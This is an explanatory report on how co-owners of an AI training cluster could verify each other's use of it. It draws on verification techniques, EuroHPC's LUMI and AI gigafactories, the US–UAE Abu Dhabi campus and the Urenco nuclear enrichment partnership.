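# Verifying how jointly owned AI compute is used when the owners distrust each other

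## What co-owners of a training cluster need to confirm

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips, linked so that they can work on a single job. The chips sit on circuit boards inside servers, which stand in racks in a data centre, a building that houses one or more clusters. A workload is any job run on a cluster. Training is the workload that produces or changes an AI model. The chips process a large amount of data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model does its task well. Inference runs a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so owners guard them closely.

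Most large clusters belong to one company or one government, but several states or research institutions can also buy one together, as European governments do through the supercomputing body EuroHPC. Each co-owner has a share in the machine and a claim on its use, while one party, the operator, runs the cluster day to day and has physical access to it. Ordinary management reports are enough for co-owners who trust the operator and one another, but those who don't will want evidence of what ran on the machine and which models came out of it. Verification means producing and checking that evidence. The literature calls the party that makes a claim about its computing the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier, and nearly every party to a shared cluster is both.

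### Two plans for building together

The obvious reason to share a cluster is cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of the leading cluster at about $3 billion in 2025 and projects $20.6 billion for 2028. Over the same years, it projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. These figures come from extending past growth rates, and the paper repeats a warning from the research group Epoch AI that such figures need careful handling.

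The case for pooling compute is that training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards, so a group of countries can split a bill that no member could afford alone. Inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, so a small country pays a small bill. By the proposal's estimate, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Mid-sized states with real talent and some hardware, termed "bridge powers" in the proposal, otherwise have to rent foreign models and risk being cut off or having their data stolen, or else limit their use of AI and fall behind. The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, with shared costs and shared licences to the resulting models.

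Abecassis and colleagues say very little about checking how members use those facilities, and they offer no scheme for finding out what a member ran. They note that members will have differing strategic interests, and they want any agreement to protect each member's existing intellectual property as well as secrets developed jointly. In one endnote, they discuss computing rented from foreign providers, who might plant vulnerabilities, manipulate a model's behaviour or cut off access. They add that advances in hardware security and verification could make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. A co-owner whose share of the cluster is in another member's country is in much the same position as a customer of such a provider. In another endnote, they point to Franco-British work on federated learning, in which each computing centre keeps its own data and contributes to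 a common training job without a single operator. This avoids some of the difficulty because members don't have to share a building, but each member would then be unsure what the others did in their own centres.

The second plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) from the research organisation Forethought, is much more concrete. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work at lower cost. Forethought presents the note as unfinished and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them.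 Other countries and investors would hold the rest, but companies would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Under Forethought's proposal, half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give each founder part of them, so that nobody could unlock the model without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought proposes these measures because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI exists.

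The draft treaty attached to the note has one clause on checking members' computing. A member that wants to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) needs the organisation's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the new model will not be able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The draft does not specify how to verify this, and it has no equivalent clause for the project's own machines. Kill switches and divided weights are means of control, but a founder still needs some way to learn that there is a reason to use a kill switch. Access to the cluster's records is also not on the draft's list of major decisions, so on a literal reading the 52 per cent shareholder could decide who sees them.

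Members of the original Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, had less to confirm than co-owners of a training cluster do. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a private American company, COMSAT, managed the system for its first fifteen years, and the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Other members had free access to inventions and technical data, and could own and operate their own ground stations. They could therefore judge the service by whether their telephone calls went through. But a co-owner of a training cluster may receive a model that works well and still not know what else the cluster was used for.

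### Splitting the question

"What ran on the cluster?" is too broad to check in one go. The most useful breakdown comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who wrote for treaties between rival states and adapted a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues likewise start from declarations: each user of a large cluster reports, confidentially, what it ran. A declared workload is one that its user has reported in this way, truthfully or not. Rewritten for co-owners, their questions are these:

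1. Were the declared workloads what their users said they were? A member that reports training a climate model may have trained something else.
2. Did the resulting models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties? A member may report its work with perfect honesty and still have skipped a safety test that the owners had agreed on.
3. Did anyone use the cluster without declaring it?
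4. Does anyone have another large cluster, hidden from the rest?

Co-owners can conclude that all use of the cluster complied with the rules if they confirm that every declared use complied and that there was no undeclared use. Both conditions must hold, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. A member with something to hide needs to beat only one check and will pick the easiest.

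Two limits of the framework matter more to co-owners than to treaty partners. First, Baker and colleagues deal only with large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Second, much verification relies on random samples and approximate measurements, which can miss small violations. In their example of a rule on training data, checking that 90 per cent of a leading model's data complies is within their scope, but checking all of it may not be. These limits are reasonable for a treaty about the most powerful models, but a co-owner may care a good deal about a job that takes one afternoon, particularly if it alters or copies the shared model.

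The rules also have to refer to something measurable. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a technical rule can miss the rule's aim. A promise that each member gets a fixed share of the machine's hours is easier to turn into a measurement than a promise of "no military use". Co-owners could restrict the training data, but Baker and colleagues point out that small models often suffice for narrow military purposes.

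Co-owners also need to confirm that the weights they receive are the ones the cluster trained. Treaty partners seldom need to check this, because each normally keeps its own models. Baker and colleagues come closest to this problem when they consider agreements to share benefits. A state that gets remote access to a foreign model under such an agreement would want to know that the answers come from that model and, under a stricter rule, that the developer isn't withholding a better one. A co-owner has both concerns and can't settle them by testing the model, since a slightly altered or older version might pass the same tests. Checking is even harder under Forethought's plan, because a founder holding one encrypted part of the weights can't run anything until enough of the others agree to unlock them.

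### One building and several owners

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several types of agreement by how well states could verify them. (Harack also signed the *Blueprint*.) They consider agreements to pool resources verifiable today, because states design international institutions to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. They concede that most of their precedents had low stakes, though the European Coal and Steel Community touched its members' core interests. By contrast, they rate rules about what data centres compute as not verifiable today, but verifiable after perhaps five years of serious effort.

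A cluster owned by parties who distrust each other falls under both headings. The good rating plausibly covers the money, staff and machine purchases, which a governing board can follow through accounts and visits. It doesn't obviously cover the computing, because a visitor can see that the servers are busy but not what they are computing.

Verification is easier in some ways when the owners share a facility. The fourth question on the list, about hidden clusters, causes much of the difficulty in verifying a treaty, but it mostly doesn't matter to co-owners who only want to know about the machine they share. It matters again if a member can take the weights and run them elsewhere. Co-owners can also set conditions before they buy. Baker and colleagues expect that chips already in use may have security flaws that can't be fixed, and they estimate that replacing four million of them would cost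 about $120 billion. Buyers of a new cluster can at least write their security requirements into the order, if a manufacturer will meet them.

Joint ownership makes other things harder. Rivals under a treaty each run their own site with their own people, whereas co-owners depend on one operator, whose staff have physical access to every machine. Co-owners also depend on one supply of chips, so a hidden flaw would affect all of them at once. If the chips come from one member's industry, the others have to take that member's word or find a way to check. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers and untrusted surroundings among the inherent problems of relying on a chip's security features. When something goes wrong, the owners must also work out whether to blame the machine's user or its operator, a problem that Baker and colleagues raise for commercial cloud providers.

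Co-owners also need secrecy. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. Under a treaty, each state can at least keep its sensitive material at home, but a co-owner brings its data, its code and perhaps its best model into a building where its rivals also have rights. Each co-owner wants to inspect the others' workloads while keeping its own private.

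### Five ways to check without seeing everything

Most proposals for getting around this combine a few basic techniques. None of them is specific to AI.

*Attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software loaded on it. Suppose the co-owners have all examined and approved version 4 of the cluster's control software. When a server starts, its chip computes a short code from the software it is loading and signs that code with a secret key stored inside the chip. A co-owner in another country can check the signature and compare the code with the one for version 4 to learn whether the server started with the approved software. This evidence is only as reliable as the protection of the key, which depends on the company that made the chip and on anyone with physical access to it.

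A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), often called an enclave, is a part of a processor that is shielded from the machine's operator and whose contents the chip can attest to. Confidential computing means running programs inside TEEs so that data stays protected while in use. If one co-owner has a secret model and another has secret test questions, both can read and approve a small testing program. Each then sends its material encrypted so that only that program on that hardware can decrypt it. The program runs the test and outputs a score, with a signature showing which program produced it. Neither side sees the other's secret. Baker and colleagues describe this procedure but doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. They cite a report by Intel that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and its competitor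 AMD.

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a party keep a record secret and later prove that it hasn't changed. Suppose that in January a co-owner computes a 64-character code from its training data file and gives the code to the others, who can't work out the data from it. If a dispute breaks out in June, the co-owner shows the file to an agreed inspector, who recomputes the code. If anyone has changed even one character of the file, the codes will differ. The inspector can't tell from the codes whether the record was true in the first place.

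*Recomputation* tests the record by running part of the work again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Say a training job took 100,000 steps and the prover saved the weights after every thousand. The verifier picks one interval at random, starts from the saved weights, feeds in the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved weights. This takes one per cent of the original job's computation. Baker and colleagues caution that results may match only approximately, and that a prover might fabricate results it never computed, which calls for further tests. The rerun also needs a machine that both sides trust. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues discuss, the verifier supplies and operates the computers while the prover controls the room around them and limits what information leaves it.

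A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation took place as stated and reveals nothing else about it. A co-owner might use one to show that the model it committed to in January scored above 80 per cent on an agreed test. The others can check the proof mathematically, without seeing the weights or trusting any chip. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, writes that such privacy-preserving methods are appealing for a treaty between the United States and China because one side can be certain that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

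Proving what a cluster computed could work in principle, but it takes too much computing. Baker and colleagues cite a published method that needs 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single inference step of a mid-sized model. Running the same model normally, the same kind of chip produces about 668 tokens (fragments of words) per second, so proving the work takes roughly 500,000 times as much computing as doing it. That estimate dates from early 2025, and they describe progress as rapid, but at that ratio proving a whole training run is far from practical. The methods they reviewed also fail to hide the model's architecture (its internal layout), which developers often treat as a trade secret.

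The techniques depend on each other. To check delivered weights, a co-owner can compute a hash of the file it received and compare it with a commitment, but the comparison is useful only if the commitment came from the real training run. To establish that origin, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which the chips sign a statement that a given model came from given code and data. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software. Certificates that would also expose a missing workload, and so help detect undeclared use, have been designed but not built.

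### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They treat the three as complementary and ask how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The labels suggest that, on a shared cluster, oversight would rely on people such as inspectors, auditors and seconded staff, proof on records and mathematics, and infrastructure on the chips, meters and network equipment in the building. The approaches overlap, since somebody must inspect the meters and a chip's signature is itself a kind of proof.

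Others have made similar distinctions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hard-to-falsify audit trails, hardware attestation and whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: one uses features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that methods relying on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knew how well they would work against staff loyal to the party whose violations they should report. Technical methods could provide firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers have built much better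 versions and tested them by attacking them.

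## EuroHPC and the US–Emirati campus, two kinds of shared cluster

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a public body whose members include the European Union and participating states. They trust one another enough to leave most checking to ordinary administration. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are backing a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi on more cautious terms, because the US government worries that China could get advanced chips or access to them.

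Neither case is quite a cluster that rivals own together. The Europeans share a machine but aren't rivals. The American government distrusts its Emirati partners enough to fit, but its control over the Abu Dhabi campus comes from licensing chip exports, not from owning a share of the computers.

### How LUMI divides its time

The LUMI supercomputer is in Kajaani, Finland, in a data centre that belongs to CSC, a non-profit Finnish computing company. According to EuroHPC JU (2022), the Joint Undertaking owns the machine and a consortium of ten countries runs it. The two jointly funded its total budget of €144.5 million. The Netherlands has since joined the consortium, which now has eleven members. CSC operates the machine day to day. The Finnish state owns 70 per cent of CSC and Finnish higher education institutions own the other 30 per cent, so the other ten members depend on an operator that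 the Finnish state controls.

LUMI's funders receive computing time in proportion to what they paid. Lappalainen puts EuroHPC's share at 50 per cent in *LUMI for Business*, a presentation for CSC. The consortium countries divide the rest according to what each invested, so a country that paid for a tenth of the consortium's half would get 5 per cent of the total computing time.

No single party approves every project on LUMI. EuroHPC allocates its half by peer review, and researchers from anywhere in Europe can apply. Each country allocates its own share under its own policies, as an extension of its national computing resources. Czech researchers, for example, apply through grant competitions, according to IT4Innovations' *Europe's most powerful supercomputer is fully available*. So a member has no say over most projects. When LUMI opened, CSC's managing director said that a fifth of its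 capacity was for companies.

LUMI can also grant time ad hoc, under a "director's share", for urgent simulations, for example during an epidemic or for reasons of national or EU security. This is sensible when the owners trust each other, but rivals would want to see records of discretionary time given to one member's security work before those of any other use.

Each partner country's share of LUMI is a number of hours in an account rather than hardware of its own, so a Danish job may run on the same processor that a Polish job used an hour earlier. This keeps the machine busy, but a member can't lock or meter its own part of it and has to rely on the accounts.

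Two systems matter for those accounts. The first is the job scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns them to processors. Schedulers on supercomputers usually record who submitted a job, which project it belonged to, how many processors it used, and when it started and stopped. The second is Puhuri, a cloud service that LUMI uses for access, allocation and billing. If nobody has falsified them, records of this kind are good evidence of how much computing each project used but poor evidence of what it was for, since a ten-hour weather simulation and ten hours of training a language model can leave very similar entries.

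The operator runs the scheduler, so it initially holds the scheduler's records. A member's right to inspect them, beyond the bills for its own projects, depends on the contracts among EuroHPC, the operator and the consortium countries. A member that suspects CSC of keeping false records can check its own use, because its researchers know which jobs they submitted and what results came back. It could then show that CSC had charged for hours they never received. It has no such check on anyone else's use, so if the accounts showed that another member had kept to its share, it would have to trust either that member or CSC.

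### What changed for AI factories and gigafactories in 2026

EuroHPC now builds machines specifically for AI. An "AI factory" combines an AI supercomputer with services for its users. On 31 August 2026, EuroHPC signed a contract with the supplier Bull for LUMI-AI, a new machine at the same Finnish site (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will host it.

Norway's part in the deal shows why a small country would accept a machine hosted in another country. It is paying €20.4 million, about 3 per cent of the initiative's total budget of more than €612 million. According to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), this share will provide more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer.

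In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the law that governs EuroHPC. Its main addition is the "AI gigafactory", a facility large enough to develop and run very large models. The Council expects AI factories to produce mainly mid-range models. For the next generation of frontier models, it expects Europe to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

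The amendment also lets an existing AI factory grow into a gigafactory, and the EU money it has already received then counts towards the EU's contribution to the larger facility. It allows member states to give EuroHPC some of their spare computing time on a factory, mainly for small companies and start-ups.

A gigafactory relies much more on private money than LUMI does. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, or buys computing time of the same value in advance. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. A consortium, which can include private companies and hardware suppliers, pays the rest and covers the running costs. The EU and the states get access time in proportion to what they paid. If the EU and the host country each paid 17 per cent, each would get 17 per cent of the time, and the consortium would get the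 other 66 per cent.

Where the EU pays towards the hardware, EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of it for at least five years. The public co-owners of a gigafactory may thus hold a minority of a machine that a private consortium operates. This is closer to the problem of distrustful co-owners than LUMI is, and the regulation accordingly has more to offer on oversight:

- By 31 January each year, the organisation that hosts the gigafactory must send EuroHPC's governing board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's time in the previous year.
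- Each contributing state makes its own agreement with EuroHPC, which sets out the state's access time and the requirements for reporting and audits.
- The contract between EuroHPC and the consortium must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU to protect its strategic interests and security. It must also give the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over disputes.
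- A public body, made up of the European Commission and the states that paid, must approve certain decisions in advance. These include a change of ultimate ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU, and access agreements with foreign entities that might raise security concerns.

A co-owner of any shared cluster would want most of these powers in its contract, but they deal mainly with money, control and hours. The yearly report has to cover only the EU's own time, which is at most about a sixth of the machine's total if the EU pays no more than its 17 per cent. The article on gigafactories doesn't require a similar report on the consortium's time or say who carries out the audit. The public body can refuse a worrying foreign customer that the consortium proposes, but the article sets out no technical means of detecting one that the consortium doesn't disclose. The clause on scrutiny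 could fill some of these gaps, depending on how the parties write each contract.

The regulation also allows gigafactories with sites in several countries. A single consortium must operate all the sites as one integrated system, with at least one hosting organisation in each host country. Each hosting organisation answers separately to the EU for the EU money it receives. This arrangement could appeal to co-owners who don't want all their computers in one member's country, although the single consortium would still run the whole system.

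### Who owns and who runs the Abu Dhabi campus

The American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The plan was for data centres able to draw 5 gigawatts of electrical power on a ten-square-mile site. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help to operate it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services from them.

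Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus's first cluster, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, of which the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The builder and the operators therefore come from different countries, whereas at LUMI a single Finnish company houses and runs the machine.

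Ownership of the chips is harder to determine. The Commerce Department's announcement named a builder and described the operators, but didn't say who would own the processors. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that Washington had approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 insisted that it could safely own such chips as well as house them. The following month, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Advanced chips in the UAE may thus belong to an American company or to G42, and a verifier would have to know which, because an export licence binds the company that holds it.

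Iran attacked the UAE in 2026 during its war with the United States and Israel, damaging two Amazon data centres there, and later threatened Stargate UAE. Reuters' sources said in September that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE, some of them underground. Officials were considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to go ahead roughly as planned, and G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned. If the project spreads out, there will be more buildings to inspect, and foreign inspectors will probably find it harder to get access to those holding military data.

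### The conditions on the chips

American conditions on chip exports now vary from deal to deal. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's general rules, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. But *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, finds that the government has still applied many of the same controls country by country or case by case. A company can therefore face detailed obligations that outsiders can't look up in a general rule.

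Under the campus's published conditions, only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use the computing directly. The two governments also promised to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, in which a provider confirms who its clients are before serving them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* requires the first data centre to meet "robust US security standards" and assigns a joint working group to monitor progress. The UAE also agreed to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to a White House description in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. That commitment gives the UAE a good deal to lose in the United States if the arrangement breaks down.

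Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology must keep it in what both sides call a Regulated Technology Environment. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) promises regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. G42 developed the environment and describes it as approved under Commerce Department guidelines in a press release carried by Medianet (2025). In a later announcement, G42 lists staff screening, continuous logging, restrictions on physical and electronic access, and the separation of controlled systems from others.

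Semafor reports that G42 screens all customers, workers and visitors at its existing data centres in the UAE, and doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work there. G42 buys hardware only from Western countries to avoid hidden Chinese access, and it keeps the computers physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, which attackers might otherwise use to get in. It also measures activity throughout its buildings. Changes in computing load could alert it to a customer training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

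This last measure comes closest to checking a workload. It could help reveal undeclared use, because large training runs are hard to carry out without a noticeable load. But G42, one of the parties that Washington wants to check, takes the measurements. Others can use the measurements as evidence only if they can confirm that the data are genuine and complete.

G42 has also announced a more ambitious system, which it calls an assurance framework, to show continuously where controlled American chips are, who has physical control of them and whether their use is authorised. The company also plans to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do and to verify the "authorized application" of AI workloads. If it worked, this system would go well beyond customer checks. So far, however, G42 has only announced a plan, and it doesn't explain in its description what the cryptography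 would prove or which party would hold the keys.

When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, it made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that its Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor compliance. In its statement, the department didn't specify whether G42 must report only where the chips are or also what they compute, how often it must report, or whether American officials can make unannounced visits.

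### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, before the campus was announced, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2024) described the accompanying Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as binding and the first of its kind. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, although the American and Emirati governments were closely consulted.

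According to a later account by Microsoft (2025), the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft consulted members of Congress from both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response to their suggestions. It also reports that the companies have built a strong compliance system that draws on industry practice and auditing standards.

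Chips went to the UAE after the agreement, though Microsoft attributes its licences to the security conditions it met and not to the agreement alone. Microsoft had already accumulated computing power there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025.

This arrangement comes closest to co-ownership of those in the UAE, because Microsoft owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board. A director can ask for financial accounts, question managers and read audit reports, which most outside customers can't do. But Microsoft's stake is in the company, not in a particular cluster, and a board seat alone doesn't allow Microsoft to check what a customer's program did. Neither of Microsoft's two descriptions of the agreement includes its text or specifies who carries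 out the audits, whether either government receives the results, or what happens if one company accuses the other of a breach.

### If one side suspected false records

If the American government believed that someone at the campus was reporting false customers or hiding a training run, it would have an advantage that EuroHPC's members lack, because American companies run the first cluster and would hold many of its records. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, as Semafor explains, a company such as Microsoft must hand over customer information subpoenaed in a criminal investigation, even if it keeps the data abroad. The government could compare those records with whatever G42 had reported. A mismatch would be useful evidence, though it wouldn't show which record was false.

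The UAE and other countries saw the same law as a threat to their control over their own data, and Semafor traces G42's security efforts partly to that concern. If the Emirati government suspected OpenAI or Oracle of misreporting what ran on Stargate UAE, it would have an advantage at the site because a company under its national security adviser built it. If G42 measures activity there as it does in its other data centres, it could compare the computing load with the operators' reports and notice that a cluster was busy when the operator had reported it idle. Proving that a declared job was really a different one would be much harder.

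Al Otaiba's promise of oversight by both governments suggests that the UAE has formal rights of its own. But the published conditions mostly address American worries, such as chips going to China or unauthorised people gaining access. The official statements describe no procedure for the UAE to check an American operator's account of a workload.

Washington also doesn't need to prove its case to anyone. If it loses confidence in G42, it can refuse the next export licence, and the UAE would have to negotiate again, as it did in 2025. The campus is therefore workable for the United States with fairly modest evidence. Co-owners of a finished cluster have that kind of leverage only if one of them controls something the others will keep needing, such as replacement chips. A European state with a complaint about a gigafactory has a contract and can go to court through EuroHPC, but a court will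 ask for evidence. If the only records come from the operator, the state would need other evidence to challenge them, such as logs checked by an outside auditor or attestations from the chips.

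## Urenco and joint ownership of plants whose technology stays hidden

Uranium enrichment is one of the longest-running cases of governments sharing sensitive plants. Enriched uranium fuels nuclear power stations, but an enrichment plant can also make material for weapons, so each partner wants evidence that the others aren't misusing it. The partners also guard the designs of their machines, which could help another country build its own plant. Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners, has worked under these conditions since 1971. Outside inspectors check its plants, so the partners don't have to rely on the operator's records alone.

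### Three owners and a committee

By 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing gas centrifuges, the machines that Urenco's plants use. They expected nuclear power to grow quickly and wanted Europe to have its own supply of fuel, so in March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to combine their work. The treaty, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), lets each country take part "on a basis of equality of interest". The three governments may not exploit the technology commercially outside the partnership. They also promise that the technology won't help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that their joint plants won't make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

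Urenco's ownership is still split equally three ways. According to its *Governance* page, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. No owner has a majority, whereas the United States would have one in Forethought's plan for an AI project.

A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the partnership and makes every decision unanimously. It rules on inspections, secrecy, equipment exports and the location of major plants, and it can issue binding directives to the companies. Urenco's board and managers run daily operations without the committee's involvement. Co-owners of a cluster could divide authority the same way, so that the largest shareholder couldn't decide alone who sees the logs.

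Because decisions must be unanimous, a government that the others suspect can veto any decision against it. A partner can take an unresolved dispute to arbitrators, but another partner can block this by objecting on security grounds, and the most serious disputes are likely to involve security. Inspections, however, don't depend on a vote. The treaty requires the partners to apply the procedures of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, or an equivalent British system, and to accept any inspections they owe to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The partners' representatives also visit one another to make sure these arrangements work, though visits are a weaker check than resident staff, which other shared facilities have used.

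After the treaty's first ten years, any government could leave with a year's notice, but the duties on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection continue until the parties agree on new arrangements. A cluster's contract would need a similar clause, because a departing co-owner keeps whatever it has learned.

### Owning a plant without seeing the technology

Urenco later expanded into the United States, where the 1992 Treaty of Washington allowed it to build a plant in New Mexico. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff brought in France, and Urenco formed a joint venture with the French company Areva, now Orano. For this venture, Urenco transferred its know-how to a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the treaty provided for Urenco and Areva to own half of ETC each, and both received licences to use its technology.

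Owning half of ETC doesn't entitle either company to see how the centrifuges work. The Cardiff treaty, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), obliges the four governments to ensure that no shareholder gains access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". The industry calls a plant on these terms a "black box", meaning that one party owns and operates it while the party that supplied the technology withholds the design. This definition comes from a 2005 article in the trade journal NuclearFuel, reprinted in the French anti-nuclear group Sortir du nucléaire's *François Fillon visite l’usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009). The article also reports that the Soviet Union and then Russia built three black-box plants in China, where the Chinese operators never see the centrifuges' components.

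Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, judges the black-box approach viable. The supplier assembles the centrifuges at the plant and encloses the sensitive parts in a casing that the operator never needs to open for maintenance. The operator can still work out several performance figures that suppliers regard as secret, and over time it learns how to run a modern plant well. Glaser notes that suppliers had used black boxes only with recipients they trusted, all of which already had nuclear weapons. That record therefore includes no test against a hostile operator.

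The black box hides the design of the supplier's centrifuges from the people who run them. The customer's uranium isn't secret, so it doesn't need hiding. Co-owners of a cluster also need to hide their data, code and weights from the operator, which trusted execution environments are designed to do.

In the United States, the partners also had to control information flowing from the plant back to its European owners. The American government can classify a plant's operating data as "Restricted Data" even if the machines are European, and the owners then need permission to receive it. A 2011 treaty, published in the UK Government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), sets out a procedure for future plants but doesn't apply to the one in New Mexico.

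The European side first writes a guide to the classified data it expects the plant to generate, with ranges based on experience elsewhere, and the American government reviews it. Before any such data goes to the Europeans, an American citizen approved by the US nuclear regulator checks that it falls within those ranges. The regulator later audits the released data by comparing a broad random sample with the guide. If some data looks new, the two sides discuss it without the Americans disclosing it, so that the Europeans can try to show that they already know such things. One limitation, acknowledged in the treaty, is that European technicians may work inside the plant and could see data before anyone has checked it.

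Co-owners of a cluster could borrow the idea of agreeing in advance on what may leave the building, then checking a sample of what does. This would suit usage statistics or test scores, which have a plausible range. A file of weights is harder to check because nobody can predict its billions of numbers before training.

The partners also continue to visit the plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited German officials to New Mexico in March 2025 to observe progress in restarting centrifuge assembly at Urenco's plant there (*Invitation to Visit the Urenco, USA Enrichment Facility*). It tied the invitation to its commitments under the 1992 treaty.

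### The inspectors' compromise

Inspectors can measure what enters and leaves a plant without entering the centrifuge halls, but they have to go inside to see whether someone has altered the equipment, and there they may see things that the owners want to hide. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements over such basic issues, particularly access, delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

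The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 to agree on safeguards for centrifuge plants. Its members were six holders of centrifuge technology, including Urenco's three governments and the United States, and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that after two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" for commercial centrifuge plants in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without advance notice, so the operator couldn't prepare for a known date. Limiting how often they could do this reduced the burden on the operator and the inspectors' exposure to sensitive equipment.

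The casings helped make this tolerable. According to Glaser, even someone who saw parts of a centrifuge would learn only some elements of its design, and would not see the manufacturing techniques and fine tolerances that make an advanced machine reliable. The compromise worked partly because inspectors could do their job without seeing the most secret parts.

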